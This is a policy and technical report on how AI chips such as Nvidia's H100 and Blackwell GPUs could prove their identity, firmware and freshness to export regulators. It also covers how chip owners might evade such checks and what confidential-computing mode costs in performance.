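# Remote attestation of AI chips to regulators and exporters

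## What remote attestation is, and why a regulator would want it

In remote attestation, a device sends signed evidence of its identity and state to a distant party, which checks it. Companies already use it on their own machines. Google, for example, remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Policy researchers have proposed using it for AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run large AI models. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones, but once a chip has left the country, neither the government nor the exporter has a reliable way to find out what happened to it.

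### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a GPU in a data centre abroad still runs the firmware its manufacturer released. Firmware is the low-level software on a chip that starts and manages it. The regulator's computer generates a single-use random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server that houses the GPU. The GPU puts the nonce and a fingerprint of its firmware into a short report and signs it, and the server sends the report back. Whoever checks the report, called the verifier, tests the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the correct firmware.

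The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that gives it too. The signature depends on a pair of keys. The chip keeps a private key to itself, while anyone may hold the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a given message, but the public key is enough to check one. Write *n* for the nonce, *h* for the firmware hash and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. The chip then computes

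signature = Sign(private key, *n* ‖ *h*)

and returns *n*, *h* and the signature. The verifier accepts the report only if the signature passes under the chip's public key, *n* is the number the regulator sent, and *h* equals the manufacturer's published value for that firmware, its reference value. A report that someone has edited or invented fails on the signature. An old, genuine report presented as new (a replay) fails on the nonce. Altered firmware fails on the hash, and so does firmware that is merely out of date.

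The verifier still has to know that the public key belongs to a real GPU and not to a program on somebody's laptop. It checks this using certificates, which are signed statements that a certain key belongs to a certain device. The manufacturer's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the next, and so on down to the key in the individual chip. The verifier needs only the root key in advance and can check the rest of the chain itself. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for security hardware, describes the same components: a key pair unique to the device, a certificate from the vendor, signed claims, and a verifier with a policy.

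If the firmware computed its own hash, a doctored version could put the original's hash in the report, so something that runs earlier must take the measurement. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a device that starts in layers: code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating-system kernel. Nothing runs before the first layer to measure it, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's account of it. That layer is part of the root of trust, the hardware and keys on which every later check depends.

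Many chips also have secure boot, so they refuse to run firmware without the manufacturer's signature. A chip with secure boot may still load an old version that the manufacturer signed and later found to be flawed, but the hash in the attestation report would reveal this to someone far away. Neither secure boot nor attestation helps with components that nobody measures. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) observe that attestation today mostly covers only a few parts of a system, and that a clever adversary might use such a shallow report to mislead the party relying on it.

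### Who does what

*RFC 9334* also supplies most of the field's vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023. It is an informational document, though people often call it a standard, and it defines roles and messages without specifying a protocol. The table matches five of its roles to the parties that would most plausibly fill them for an exported AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls.

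| Role | Task | Likely holder for an exported AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's keys and its ability to measure itself | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that acceptable evidence should match | The manufacturer, as author of the firmware |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | The manufacturer, a government laboratory or an independent auditor |
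| Relying party | Acts on the result | BIS, or the exporter deciding whether to keep supplying a customer |

A regulator could verify the evidence itself, but few would want to. In a 2026 draft listed among IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, Birkholz and several co-authors call it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence, because it can be so complex. The manufacturer is the obvious party to take over this work, and Nvidia has begun to do so. In November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to install its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia will use the tool to verify the identity and location of hardware during BIS inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

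*RFC 9334* allows one organisation to hold several roles, so a manufacturer can be both endorser and verifier. The regulator then learns about exported chips from the company that profits from exporting them. A government could reduce that dependence by running its own verifier with the manufacturer's certificates and reference values, but replacing the endorser would be harder. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists among its assumptions that the manufacturer does not know the chips' attestation keys. A manufacturer that had kept copies could sign any report it liked.

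Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route the messages. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and presents that result to the relying party, as a citizen gets a passport from one office and shows it at a border. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and gets the result back directly, as an employer might call an applicant's former employers.

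The choice of model matters more to a regulator than it would to a bank or a cloud customer, because it determines who learns of a failed result first. Under the passport model, a failed result goes back to the attester's side, in practice the chip's owner, who can withhold it. The owner can also keep showing a good result after the chip's state has changed, so the regulator would need to set an age limit on results. Under the background-check model, the regulator receives the failed result and also has the evidence, which it could ask a second verifier to check. But raw evidence may disclose more about the owner's machines than a bare pass or fail.

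### When the owner is the adversary

Engineers developed attestation for AI chips to serve companies that rent GPUs, rather than regulators. Such a company may fear that the cloud operator, or an intruder in the operator's systems, will read its data or copy its model. Confidential computing protects against this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Before the company sends its data or model, it asks for an attestation that the TEE is genuine and runs the expected software.

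This works largely because the customer is withholding something. In one use case in *RFC 9334*, a manufacturer sells devices containing a machine-learning model and releases the key to decrypt the model only after a device has passed attestation, so a device that fails or doesn't respond gets no key. The owner of an exported GPU has already paid for the chip and put it to use, so refusing to attest has no consequences unless a law or contract imposes them. The Trusted Computing Group says more generally that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs its results where nobody looks, and that it needs privileges to grant or withhold.

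The owner also has physical possession of the chip. Designers have dealt with this problem before. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases, including phones, a device's owner must be unable to extract its keys, because an owner who had them could forge evidence. An export regulator faces a harder version of the problem, since a state or a large company has far more money and patience than a phone thief. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could withstand such attackers substantial, though narrowing. He rates attestation built on existing commercial hardware as a near-term engineering job, and says the hardened version still requires research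 and development.

An owner can also evade attestation without attacking the chip or breaking any cryptography. Whoever controls the network and the power supply can block the regulator's request, claim an outage, switch the GPU off, or pass the request to another GPU that is compliant (a relay). If the keys remain secure and the regulator can rule out relays, the owner can only send a true report or none, so much depends on how the regulator treats a missing report. By default in *RFC 9334*, the relying party does not believe a device is compliant until it sees a valid result. This rule is easy to apply for a bank that can refuse a connection, but harder for a regulator monitoring a large fleet, in which some chips will always be broken, in storage or offline for legitimate reasons.

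How strong the protection has to be depends on what sort of owner it faces. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The covert adversary is the interesting case, because this owner would cheat but badly wants not to be caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about verifying agreements between states, takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the condition under which the risk of exposure deters such a party:

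chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Suppose a cloud company could make $20 million by diverting chips, but would lose $200 million in future supplies if caught. It should stay honest once the chance of detection exceeds 10 per cent, and imperfect attestation might well make detection that likely.

The same inequality is less reassuring for smuggling. CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) points out that a smuggler can typically set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. A disposable company has almost nothing to lose, so even certain detection would not deter its owners unless it came early enough to stop the chips or make them useless.

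### Four different claims

When people speak of a chip "attesting to a regulator", they may mean that it reports which chip it is, how it is configured, what it is doing, or where it is. CNAS recounts a smuggling case that shows why these four claims should be kept separate. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Even if every chip had produced a perfect signed report of its identity and configuration before and after the journey, those reports would not have shown that it had moved.

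The reports would have established identity each time, because they would have come from the same genuine chips with the same keys and certificates. But a certificate shows only that the manufacturer made the device. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of office laptops, where a company may want to allow only the healthy laptops it owns onto its network, rather than every healthy laptop of the same make. A regulator would likewise need a register that ties each chip's key to an export licence and a buyer. Even then, the regulator could not tell from the key that the buyer had quietly handed the chip to someone else.

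The chips' configuration (their firmware and settings) would probably have matched as well, since moving a server does not change its firmware. Checking the configuration is useful when the firmware enforces a rule or keeps a count, because the regulator needs to know that the right firmware is running before it can believe anything the firmware reports.

Verifying what a chip has been doing is harder, because the hash it recorded at startup is the same whether it then trains a large language model, simulates the weather or sits idle. A regulator needs readings taken while the chip works, or an attestation that covers the program itself. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. He says tamper-resistant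 metering on the chip still requires research and development.

Knowing the chip's location would have caught the smuggler, but the exchange described above does not establish it. Under the leading proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives after time *t* can be at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that several dozen such servers would suffice, at a cost below $1 million over several years. The test can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far, since a slow network can also cause a long delay. It also relies on the claim of identity, because without a signature from a known chip the server could not tell which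 machine it was timing. *Tracking AI Chips*, a separate study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the further questions that location raises.

### What policy researchers have proposed

The case for remote attestation starts with a gap in export enforcement. In a December 2024 working paper, CNAS argued that exporters and Commerce Department officials have no reliable way to know who possesses AI chips after export or how the chips are used. The government therefore applies blanket controls, which burden harmless buyers, and relies on a blacklist, which buyers can easily evade by setting up a new shell company.

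*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, is an early and detailed proposal for closing the gap with hardware. CNAS (2024) released it with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report separates verification from operating licences. Verification lets a chip's user make claims that an outsider can check, such as how much computation a training run consumed or which dataset it used, without handing over the sensitive data. An operating licence is a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically and without which the chip stops working, so users who refuse verification could lose the use of their chips. Both would depend on a hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The report estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. In the meantime,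 it suggests using chips that show indelible signs of tampering in places that inspectors can visit occasionally.

Later proposals put more weight on enforcement. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described an "offline licensing" scheme in which, by Ansari's account, a GPU drops to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence runs out. They also proposed restricting fast connections to a pre-authorised set of chips, so that an owner could not assemble a large training cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on an August 2024 workshop, treats training activity, cluster configuration, location and licensing as separate problems, each with its own open questions. Ansari extended the list to 20 mechanisms and asked which could support an international treaty. He found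 that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and proof of what a training run did, are the least mature.

Attestation is only the reporting part of these schemes, and it appeals to exporters because trustworthy reports might replace broader bans. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the US government worried about smuggling through third countries, reliable evidence of chips' location could let companies keep selling there. Congress has been considering a version of this idea in the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track where their advanced processors are, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious about undoing existing controls. They write that doing so might require extremely high confidence, and that governments would probably still want several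 layers of defence.

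## What a single Nvidia GPU can prove about itself

Nvidia's H100 can already produce a signed report of its identity and firmware. Nvidia has published an outline of how this works and some of the software, but it keeps most of the firmware closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University worked out much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They recorded the communication between an H100 and its driver, the software through which a server controls the GPU, and compared the recordings with Nvidia's patents and source code.

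### Keys and certificates

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different secret, called the device identity key, into each GPU's fuses, which are tiny circuit elements that can't be reset once set. Gu and colleagues found evidence that only a small security processor called SEC2 can read the key.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key. It derives this key at startup by mixing the fused secret with measurements of certain firmware:

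attestation key = Derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The attestation key changes if that firmware changes. A regulator that wants a lasting register of exported chips should therefore record the identity key, which stays the same through updates.

Five certificates connect the attestation key to Nvidia. The table lists them from the top of the chain to the bottom.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it does |
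|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own stored copy | Starts the chain; Nvidia signs it with its own root key |
| Model | The driver | Links the root to the provisioner |
| Provisioner | The driver | Vouches for the device identity certificate |
| Device identity | The GPU | Identifies one particular chip as Nvidia's |
| Attestation | The GPU | Holds the public key that checks the report |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it. The driver runs on the owner's machine, so the owner could otherwise alter it to supply a chain ending in their own root key. The other four certificates can safely pass through the owner's machine because each needs a valid signature from the level above.

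Before the GPU can sign anything, it must start up, with each component authenticating the next. Gu and colleagues take the order from a post by an Nvidia engineer on the company's developer forum. On boards that have one, a separate Microchip security chip comes first. The GPU's foundation security processor follows, then its system processor, which manages the rest of the GPU, and finally SEC2. The driver delivers some of these components' firmware each time the GPU starts, so the foundation security processor checks Nvidia's signature on it before running it.

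### What the report contains

The verifier and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets components inside a computer authenticate one another, exchange keys and report measurements. The verifier first collects and checks the certificates, then sends a nonce with its request for a report.

The report has two main parts. The first is a list of 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component or setting, the size of the record and a code for the type of measurement. The second is a block of data with the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS, which is the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifier uses these version numbers to look up the expected values. The GPU signs the report with the private attestation key.

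The report gives a driver version but does not measure the driver. A user on Nvidia's developer forum described loading a modified driver and finding that verification still passed, in the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* According to a reply, the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The driver itself runs on the server's main processor, so the GPU's measurements cannot cover it. A regulator relying on readings that the driver collects, such as how busy the GPU has been, would need other evidence that nobody had altered the driver.

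Because the measurements include fuses, they can also change for innocent reasons. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, a diagnostic tool can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by setting fuses, and the GPU then works normally. Nvidia warns that drivers older than version r550.127.05 do not recognise the repair, so a genuine GPU can fail attestation. A regulator would need a way to investigate failures before treating them as evidence of tampering.

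### How the verifier checks it

The verifier checks the certificate chain and queries an Nvidia online service to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Revocation is mainly for leaked keys and certificates issued in error. In principle, Nvidia could also revoke the certificate of a smuggled chip. The chip would then fail attestation, but it would still work for an owner who doesn't need attestation.

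If the chain is valid, the verifier checks the signature on the report and downloads two reference files from Nvidia, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version. These files list the correct measurements for each release. Nvidia signs them, and the verifier checks their signatures and certificates too. It then compares the measurements in the report with the listed values, and the check fails if any of them differ.

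Whether a GPU passes also depends on which exceptions the verifier allows. Nvidia marks the reference files for pre-release drivers by putting their certificates "on hold", a temporary form of revocation. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, a change log for its remote verification service, GPUs running such drivers passed by default until December 2024, and since then have passed only if the request explicitly allows it. A regulator accepting results from a GPU's owner would need to know whether the owner had allowed pre-release drivers.

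The result comes as a set of signed tokens, one for the whole request and one for each device. Nvidia follows *RFC 9711*, an IETF standard for attestation tokens. The current version of Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 possible claims for each GPU. Many record a single step of the check, such as whether the nonce matched, whether a reference file arrived or when a certificate expires. Others describe the chip: its model, unique identifier, driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot is on and whether anyone has enabled debugging.

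A regulator should read these claims individually rather than rely on the overall pass. An old firmware release can still match its own reference file, so a regulator that requires a minimum version has to check the version numbers itself. It should also check the debugging claim, because debugging facilities are meant to give engineers access that normal users lack.

In confidential-computing mode, the GPU will not accept work until someone marks it as ready, which a successful attestation does not do automatically. Nvidia leaves that decision to the user or to the system that manages the user's machines. This suits a company renting a GPU, but it gives a regulator no power over the owner, who controls the setting. An operating licence of the kind CNAS proposed would have to take that control away from the owner.

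### Who runs the verifier

Nvidia offers two ways to make the comparison. The first is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which opened in July 2023 with support for the H100. Software on the server collects the evidence and sends it to NRAS, which checks it and returns the signed tokens. Nvidia runs NRAS inside its own trusted execution environment, so the verifier can also be attested.

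The second is a local verifier, a program that makes the same comparison on the GPU's own server. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the program is not fully independent, because it still fetches reference files and certificate status from the company's cloud services. Buying verification from another company may not remove this dependence either. When Intel's paid service attests a processor and a GPU together, it examines only the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's to NRAS.

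Nvidia ranks the remote route as most secure in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. That ranking makes sense for a customer who trusts Nvidia and is worried about a cloud operator. For a regulator, a bare "pass" from a local verifier would be weak evidence, because the suspected party controls the machine the verifier runs on. NRAS removes that problem but leaves the regulator dependent on the chip's manufacturer for the verdict.

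A regulator would probably do better to use the background-check model and run its own verifier. Nvidia's current attestation software is open source, so the regulator could inspect the verification code. It would still need Nvidia's certificates, reference files and revocation service.

Nvidia also records IP addresses together with each GPU's unique identity, according to the NRAS privacy notice. An export regulator might want this data because it could hint at a chip's location, but the evidence is weak, since an owner can route the request through a server in another country. In the notice, Nvidia also promises to use the data only for providing the service, security, debugging and troubleshooting, and to delete it once it is no longer needed for those purposes.

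### What a pass leaves open

When attestation succeeds, a regulator knows that a genuine Nvidia GPU with a particular identity signed the report, and that its measured firmware and settings matched Nvidia's reference values. None of the 31 claims covers who owns the GPU, where it is or what program it is running.

A pass supports a limited conclusion about the period after the report. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that hardware protections prevent changes to the firmware after it loads, until the next reset. If those protections hold, the measured firmware stays in place until then. But the owner can reset the GPU at any time and load a different release that Nvidia has signed, and a regulator who requested only one report would not find out.

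Gaps between attestation reports rarely matter to commercial users. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", after which the customer releases its secrets and starts work. A regulator monitoring chips for several years would have to repeat the request, and would still learn little about what happened between reports.

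The evidence is also only as reliable as the chip's resistance to tampering by its owner. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the confidential-computing design covers software attacks and basic physical attacks, such as listening to the connection between processor and GPU, but not sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues say that opening a modern GPU package to reach its internal connections is difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip. That risk is a good deterrent to an attacker with one valuable GPU, but an owner with thousands, and perhaps a government's backing, can accept losing a few. Each chip has its own identity key, so extracting one would let the owner forge reports for that GPU without exposing the keys of the others.

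### What outsiders cannot inspect

Public sources disagree about which component produces the attestation report. Speakers in a 2023 talk at GTC, Nvidia's conference, said it was the foundation security processor, but in the company's patents it is SEC2. Gu and colleagues think SEC2 is more likely but could not confirm it, because the firmware is closed. They argue that the answer makes no difference to security, since users must trust both processors anyway.

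They also could not see how the system processor hands over to SEC2 during startup. The driver's source code suggests that this order may be reversed on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, with SEC2 starting the system processor.

Another gap is in the hardware registers, small storage locations that hold a chip's settings and status. Confidential-computing mode hides most of them from the server. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16-megabyte register space of an H100 in this mode and found 1,042 locations that still returned a non-zero value, about 0.02 per cent of the total. Nvidia publishes no general description of what its registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why these locations have to stay visible.

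This means a regulator cannot commission a complete review of the system from public material, though it is not evidence of a flaw in the attestation report. The regulator would have to trust Nvidia's design or get access to the firmware and hardware documents under a confidentiality agreement. It seems reasonable for a government that already licenses Nvidia's exports to ask for that access.

### When confidential computing is necessary

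A GPU can attest without being in confidential-computing mode. Nvidia's current software has a general option that needs only a supported GPU, and a separate option for confidential-computing mode. The separate option requires the GPU to be attached to a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's operator cannot read. That virtual machine needs a processor with one of two security features, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV).

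The general option may be enough for an exporter who wants to know whether a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. The confidential mode helps when the regulator also cares about the software around the GPU, because the processor can measure what loads into the virtual machine, including the driver, which the GPU's own report omits. If the regulator knows and approves all of that software, it can also learn something about the workload. Intel therefore considers a GPU report alone an incomplete basis for confidential computing and prefers to combine it with the processor's report.

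Confidential mode protects the workload from regulators too. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because an outsider could use them to infer what the chip is doing. The server's management controller, a small computer that technicians use for maintenance, gets only general information about the card's health. A development version of the mode keeps the counters available, but Nvidia intends it for tuning software. In practice, a regulator would have to choose between verifying the program inside the protected area and watching the chip's activity from outside.

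The mode is available on the H20 and H800, two Hopper chips that Nvidia adapted for China to meet US export limits. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* give minimum firmware versions for both, alongside those for the H100 and H200.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the procedure for attesting a single GPU as identical to Hopper's, with the same software and claims. NRAS added support for Blackwell in January 2025.

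Blackwell's larger changes are to the confidential mode. On Hopper, a customer can place eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic between them over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. It can also encrypt data directly on the link to a compatible processor, whereas Hopper has to copy encrypted data through a shared area of memory.

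Vera Rubin, the newest of the three, extends the protected area to a whole rack. Nvidia says on a product page that one system joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single security domain, with performance close to that of an unencrypted system. The performance claim is not an independent measurement.

### What the confidential mode costs

If a regulator required the confidential mode, it would reduce performance for honest owners. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, measured this loss in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Their test machine had two Intel Xeon processors with TDX and eight B200 GPUs, a Blackwell model. They ran each workload twice on the same hardware and disks, once with the protections on and once with them off.

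| Workload | Cost of the confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| Running a model on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% less output |
| Running a large model on four GPUs, adapted software | About 1.5% less output |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs, adapted software | About 3% less output |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs | 11% more time per step |
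| Training a dense model on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step |
| Training a dense model on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

The gap between standard and adapted software has little to do with the GPU's ability to calculate, which the mode hardly affects. The delay arises when the server and the GPU communicate. Each time the server sends the GPU a piece of work, encryption adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, a language model needed about 185 such submissions for each step of its output, which predicts a delay of

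185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

per step. Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28 milliseconds. Without the protections the whole step took 4.51 milliseconds, so the delay cut output by a third. Software can avoid most of it by bundling many submissions into one. In an artificial test designed to isolate the effect, bundling reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The standard software also made the GPU wait while results travelled back to the server. The adapted version moves that transfer to a separate worker so that the GPU can continue. GPU makers and software developers therefore don't need new hardware to remove most of the slowdown in running models.

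The overhead is harder to fix in training. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and Blackwell encrypts all this traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18 per cent, depending on the kind of transfer. They regard this part of the overhead as a hardware limit. They summarise the training overhead as 10 to 13 per cent, which leaves out the 24 per cent they measured with 8-bit numbers.

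These results are least informative about training a very large model across many servers, the case that matters most to many regulators, because the benchmark used only one server. Asad and Grunseid note that the confidential mode on their system blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data must take a slower route through the processor. They did not measure the effect. Training on thousands of GPUs depends heavily on such transfers, so it would be unsafe to assume that the overhead would stay near 13 per cent.

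Other tests of running models give similar figures. Nvidia's own test on the HGX B300, a newer Blackwell system, found 1.0 to 7.5 per cent less output, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and their length. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100. The two tests used different models and software, so they do not show how much of the improvement, if any, came from the new chips.

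These overheads all come from the confidential mode, not from producing a report. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation itself, but Nvidia says it adds no delay to individual requests once a workload is running. A rule that required a chip to report only its identity and firmware could avoid the encryption overhead by using the general option.

### Accelerators from other makers

A verifier built for Nvidia's GPUs cannot check another company's, because the root certificate, the reference files and the revocation service all belong to Nvidia. Gu and colleagues describe Nvidia's system as the first commercial confidential computing for GPUs. Earlier designs came from researchers who could not change the hardware. Graviton, a 2018 proposal, required modifications to the GPU's command processor, so its designers had to test it by emulation. Researchers have also built designs for other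 types of AI accelerator, and they generally had more freedom to alter those chips.

AMD makes both processors and AI accelerators. Its SEV technology, which Nvidia's confidential mode can use, attests a virtual machine on an AMD processor. SEV evidence does not establish the identity or firmware of an AMD Instinct accelerator. To check those, a regulator would need a separate report and AMD's certificates.

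Google's case is different because the remote checks in its data centres cover its own property. To convince a foreign government, Google would have to let that government's verifier examine the evidence. It would also have to provide reference values that the government had reason to trust.

With a Chinese maker such as Huawei, the main difficulty would be the endorser's role. A US verifier would have to accept Huawei's certificates as proof that a chip was genuine, although the US government restricts trade with the company. This would be a major problem for an agreement in which both countries had to account for their accelerators, but it matters little for US export controls, which mostly concern chips going to China.

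## Showing that a report is fresh and comes from the right chip

A report can have a valid signature from a genuine GPU and still mislead a regulator. The owner may have saved an old report and sent it again, or obtained the report from a different machine. The report may also be out of date because the owner changed the firmware after the GPU signed it. Each problem has its own remedies, and nearly all of them assume the owner cannot extract the chip's keys.

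### Old reports

A nonce exposes a replayed report, but it dates only the signature and not the measurements. As *RFC 9334*, IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, points out, a device may have generated the values in a report long before it signs them. If the verifier trusts the device to state that delay, it can calculate

maximum age of a measurement = time since the verifier sent the nonce + delay between measurement and signature

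Suppose a GPU measured its firmware when it started 30 days ago, and now replies to a nonce within two seconds. The signature is at most two seconds old, but the measurement is 30 days old. That may be acceptable on an Nvidia GPU, because Nvidia says the firmware cannot change until the next reset.

IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft about attestation in certificate requests, allows either the verifier or the relying party to generate the nonce. A regulator that uses the manufacturer as its verifier should generate its own nonce. If the manufacturer's result includes the nonce from the evidence, the regulator can check freshness itself.

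A chip with a trustworthy clock could sign the time instead. This would suit a data centre that rarely connects to the outside world, because the chip could produce dated reports for the owner to send later. But in many trusted execution environments the only clock is outside the protected area, where the owner may be able to change it.

Nonces also become cumbersome for a large fleet, because the verifier has to store one for every outstanding request. A shared epoch identifier avoids this. A distributor broadcasts a new value at intervals, and every chip includes the latest value in its reports. This gives a looser guarantee of freshness than a nonce. If a regulator broadcasts a value every hour, and also accepts the previous one to allow for slow networks, a report could be almost two hours old.

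The IETF warns that someone who delays these broadcasts could trick a verifier into accepting old evidence as fresh. A regulator could avoid most of this risk by running both the distributor and the verifier. The chip's owner could then delay only the chip's copy of the identifier, and the verifier would reject a report based on it as out of date.

### Changes between checks

Even if a report is fresh, the owner can change the chip immediately after it signs the report. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure energy use in a city. Someone could alter a sensor's software to give false readings, then restore the original software just before the scheduled check.

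An export regulator that checks a GPU every day at noon would have the same problem if the owner temporarily loaded an older firmware release that the manufacturer has signed but the regulator no longer accepts.

| Time | What happens to the GPU | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 12:00 | It attests with the approved firmware | Pass |
| Monday, 12:05 | The owner resets it and loads the older release | Nothing |
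| Tuesday, 11:50 | The owner resets it and restores the approved release | Nothing |
| Tuesday, 12:00 | It attests again | Pass |

Both reports were accurate, but the GPU ran the older release for 23 hours and 45 minutes of the 24 hours between checks. If the owner had left the older release in place, the regulator would have found it at noon on Tuesday. A regulator who checks at a fixed time each day will therefore find a lasting change within a day but may never find a temporary one.

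Now suppose the regulator checks at random moments, on average once an hour. If every moment is equally likely, the chance that a change lasting *d* hours escapes all checks is

P(unseen) = e^(−*d*)

| How long the change lasts | Chance that a check finds it |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 4 hours | 98% |
| 23 hours 45 minutes | Over 99.99% |

The risk of being caught also grows with each change. An owner who made a ten-minute change every day for 30 days would be exposed for five hours in total, and the regulator would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one change. Random checks would therefore be very effective against an owner who needs different firmware for a training run lasting weeks, but much less effective against one who needs it for only a few minutes, for example to alter a stored record.

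Frequent checks seem practical. Manifold Labs, which rents out GPUs belonging to anonymous providers, makes each server attest about every 72 minutes. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as already in commercial use. Each check uses a new nonce, and a server that fails gets no more work. However, the interval is roughly fixed, so a provider could anticipate the next check.

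Even an unannounced request gives the owner some warning, because it travels through the owner's network. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon note that malicious software could detect the request and erase itself before the device replies. On an Nvidia GPU, restoring the approved firmware would require a reset, so the regulator could set a deadline too short for a reset. An owner who misses the deadline could still blame the network.

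*ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) removes the warning by having the device measure itself. At set times, the device records the time and a hash of its memory, and authenticates both with a secret key. The verifier collects the records later. A GPU that did this hourly could deliver 24 records in one daily collection, including any from a period when the network was down. The owner could delete a record but not forge one, and the gap would be suspicious.

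Carpent and colleagues also propose measuring at irregular intervals that the device calculates from its secret key, so that nobody else can predict the next measurement. The design needs a clock that software cannot change. They tested it on small embedded computers rather than GPUs. On one board, measuring 10 megabytes of memory took about 286 milliseconds, but handing over stored records took 0.015 milliseconds.

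### Recording that a change took place

More frequent checks shorten the gaps between checks but don't eliminate them. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon instead add a small hardware component that records when the program memory last changed. The device includes this record in its authenticated report, and no software can overwrite it. Restoring the original program doesn't help the attacker, because the hardware records that change too.

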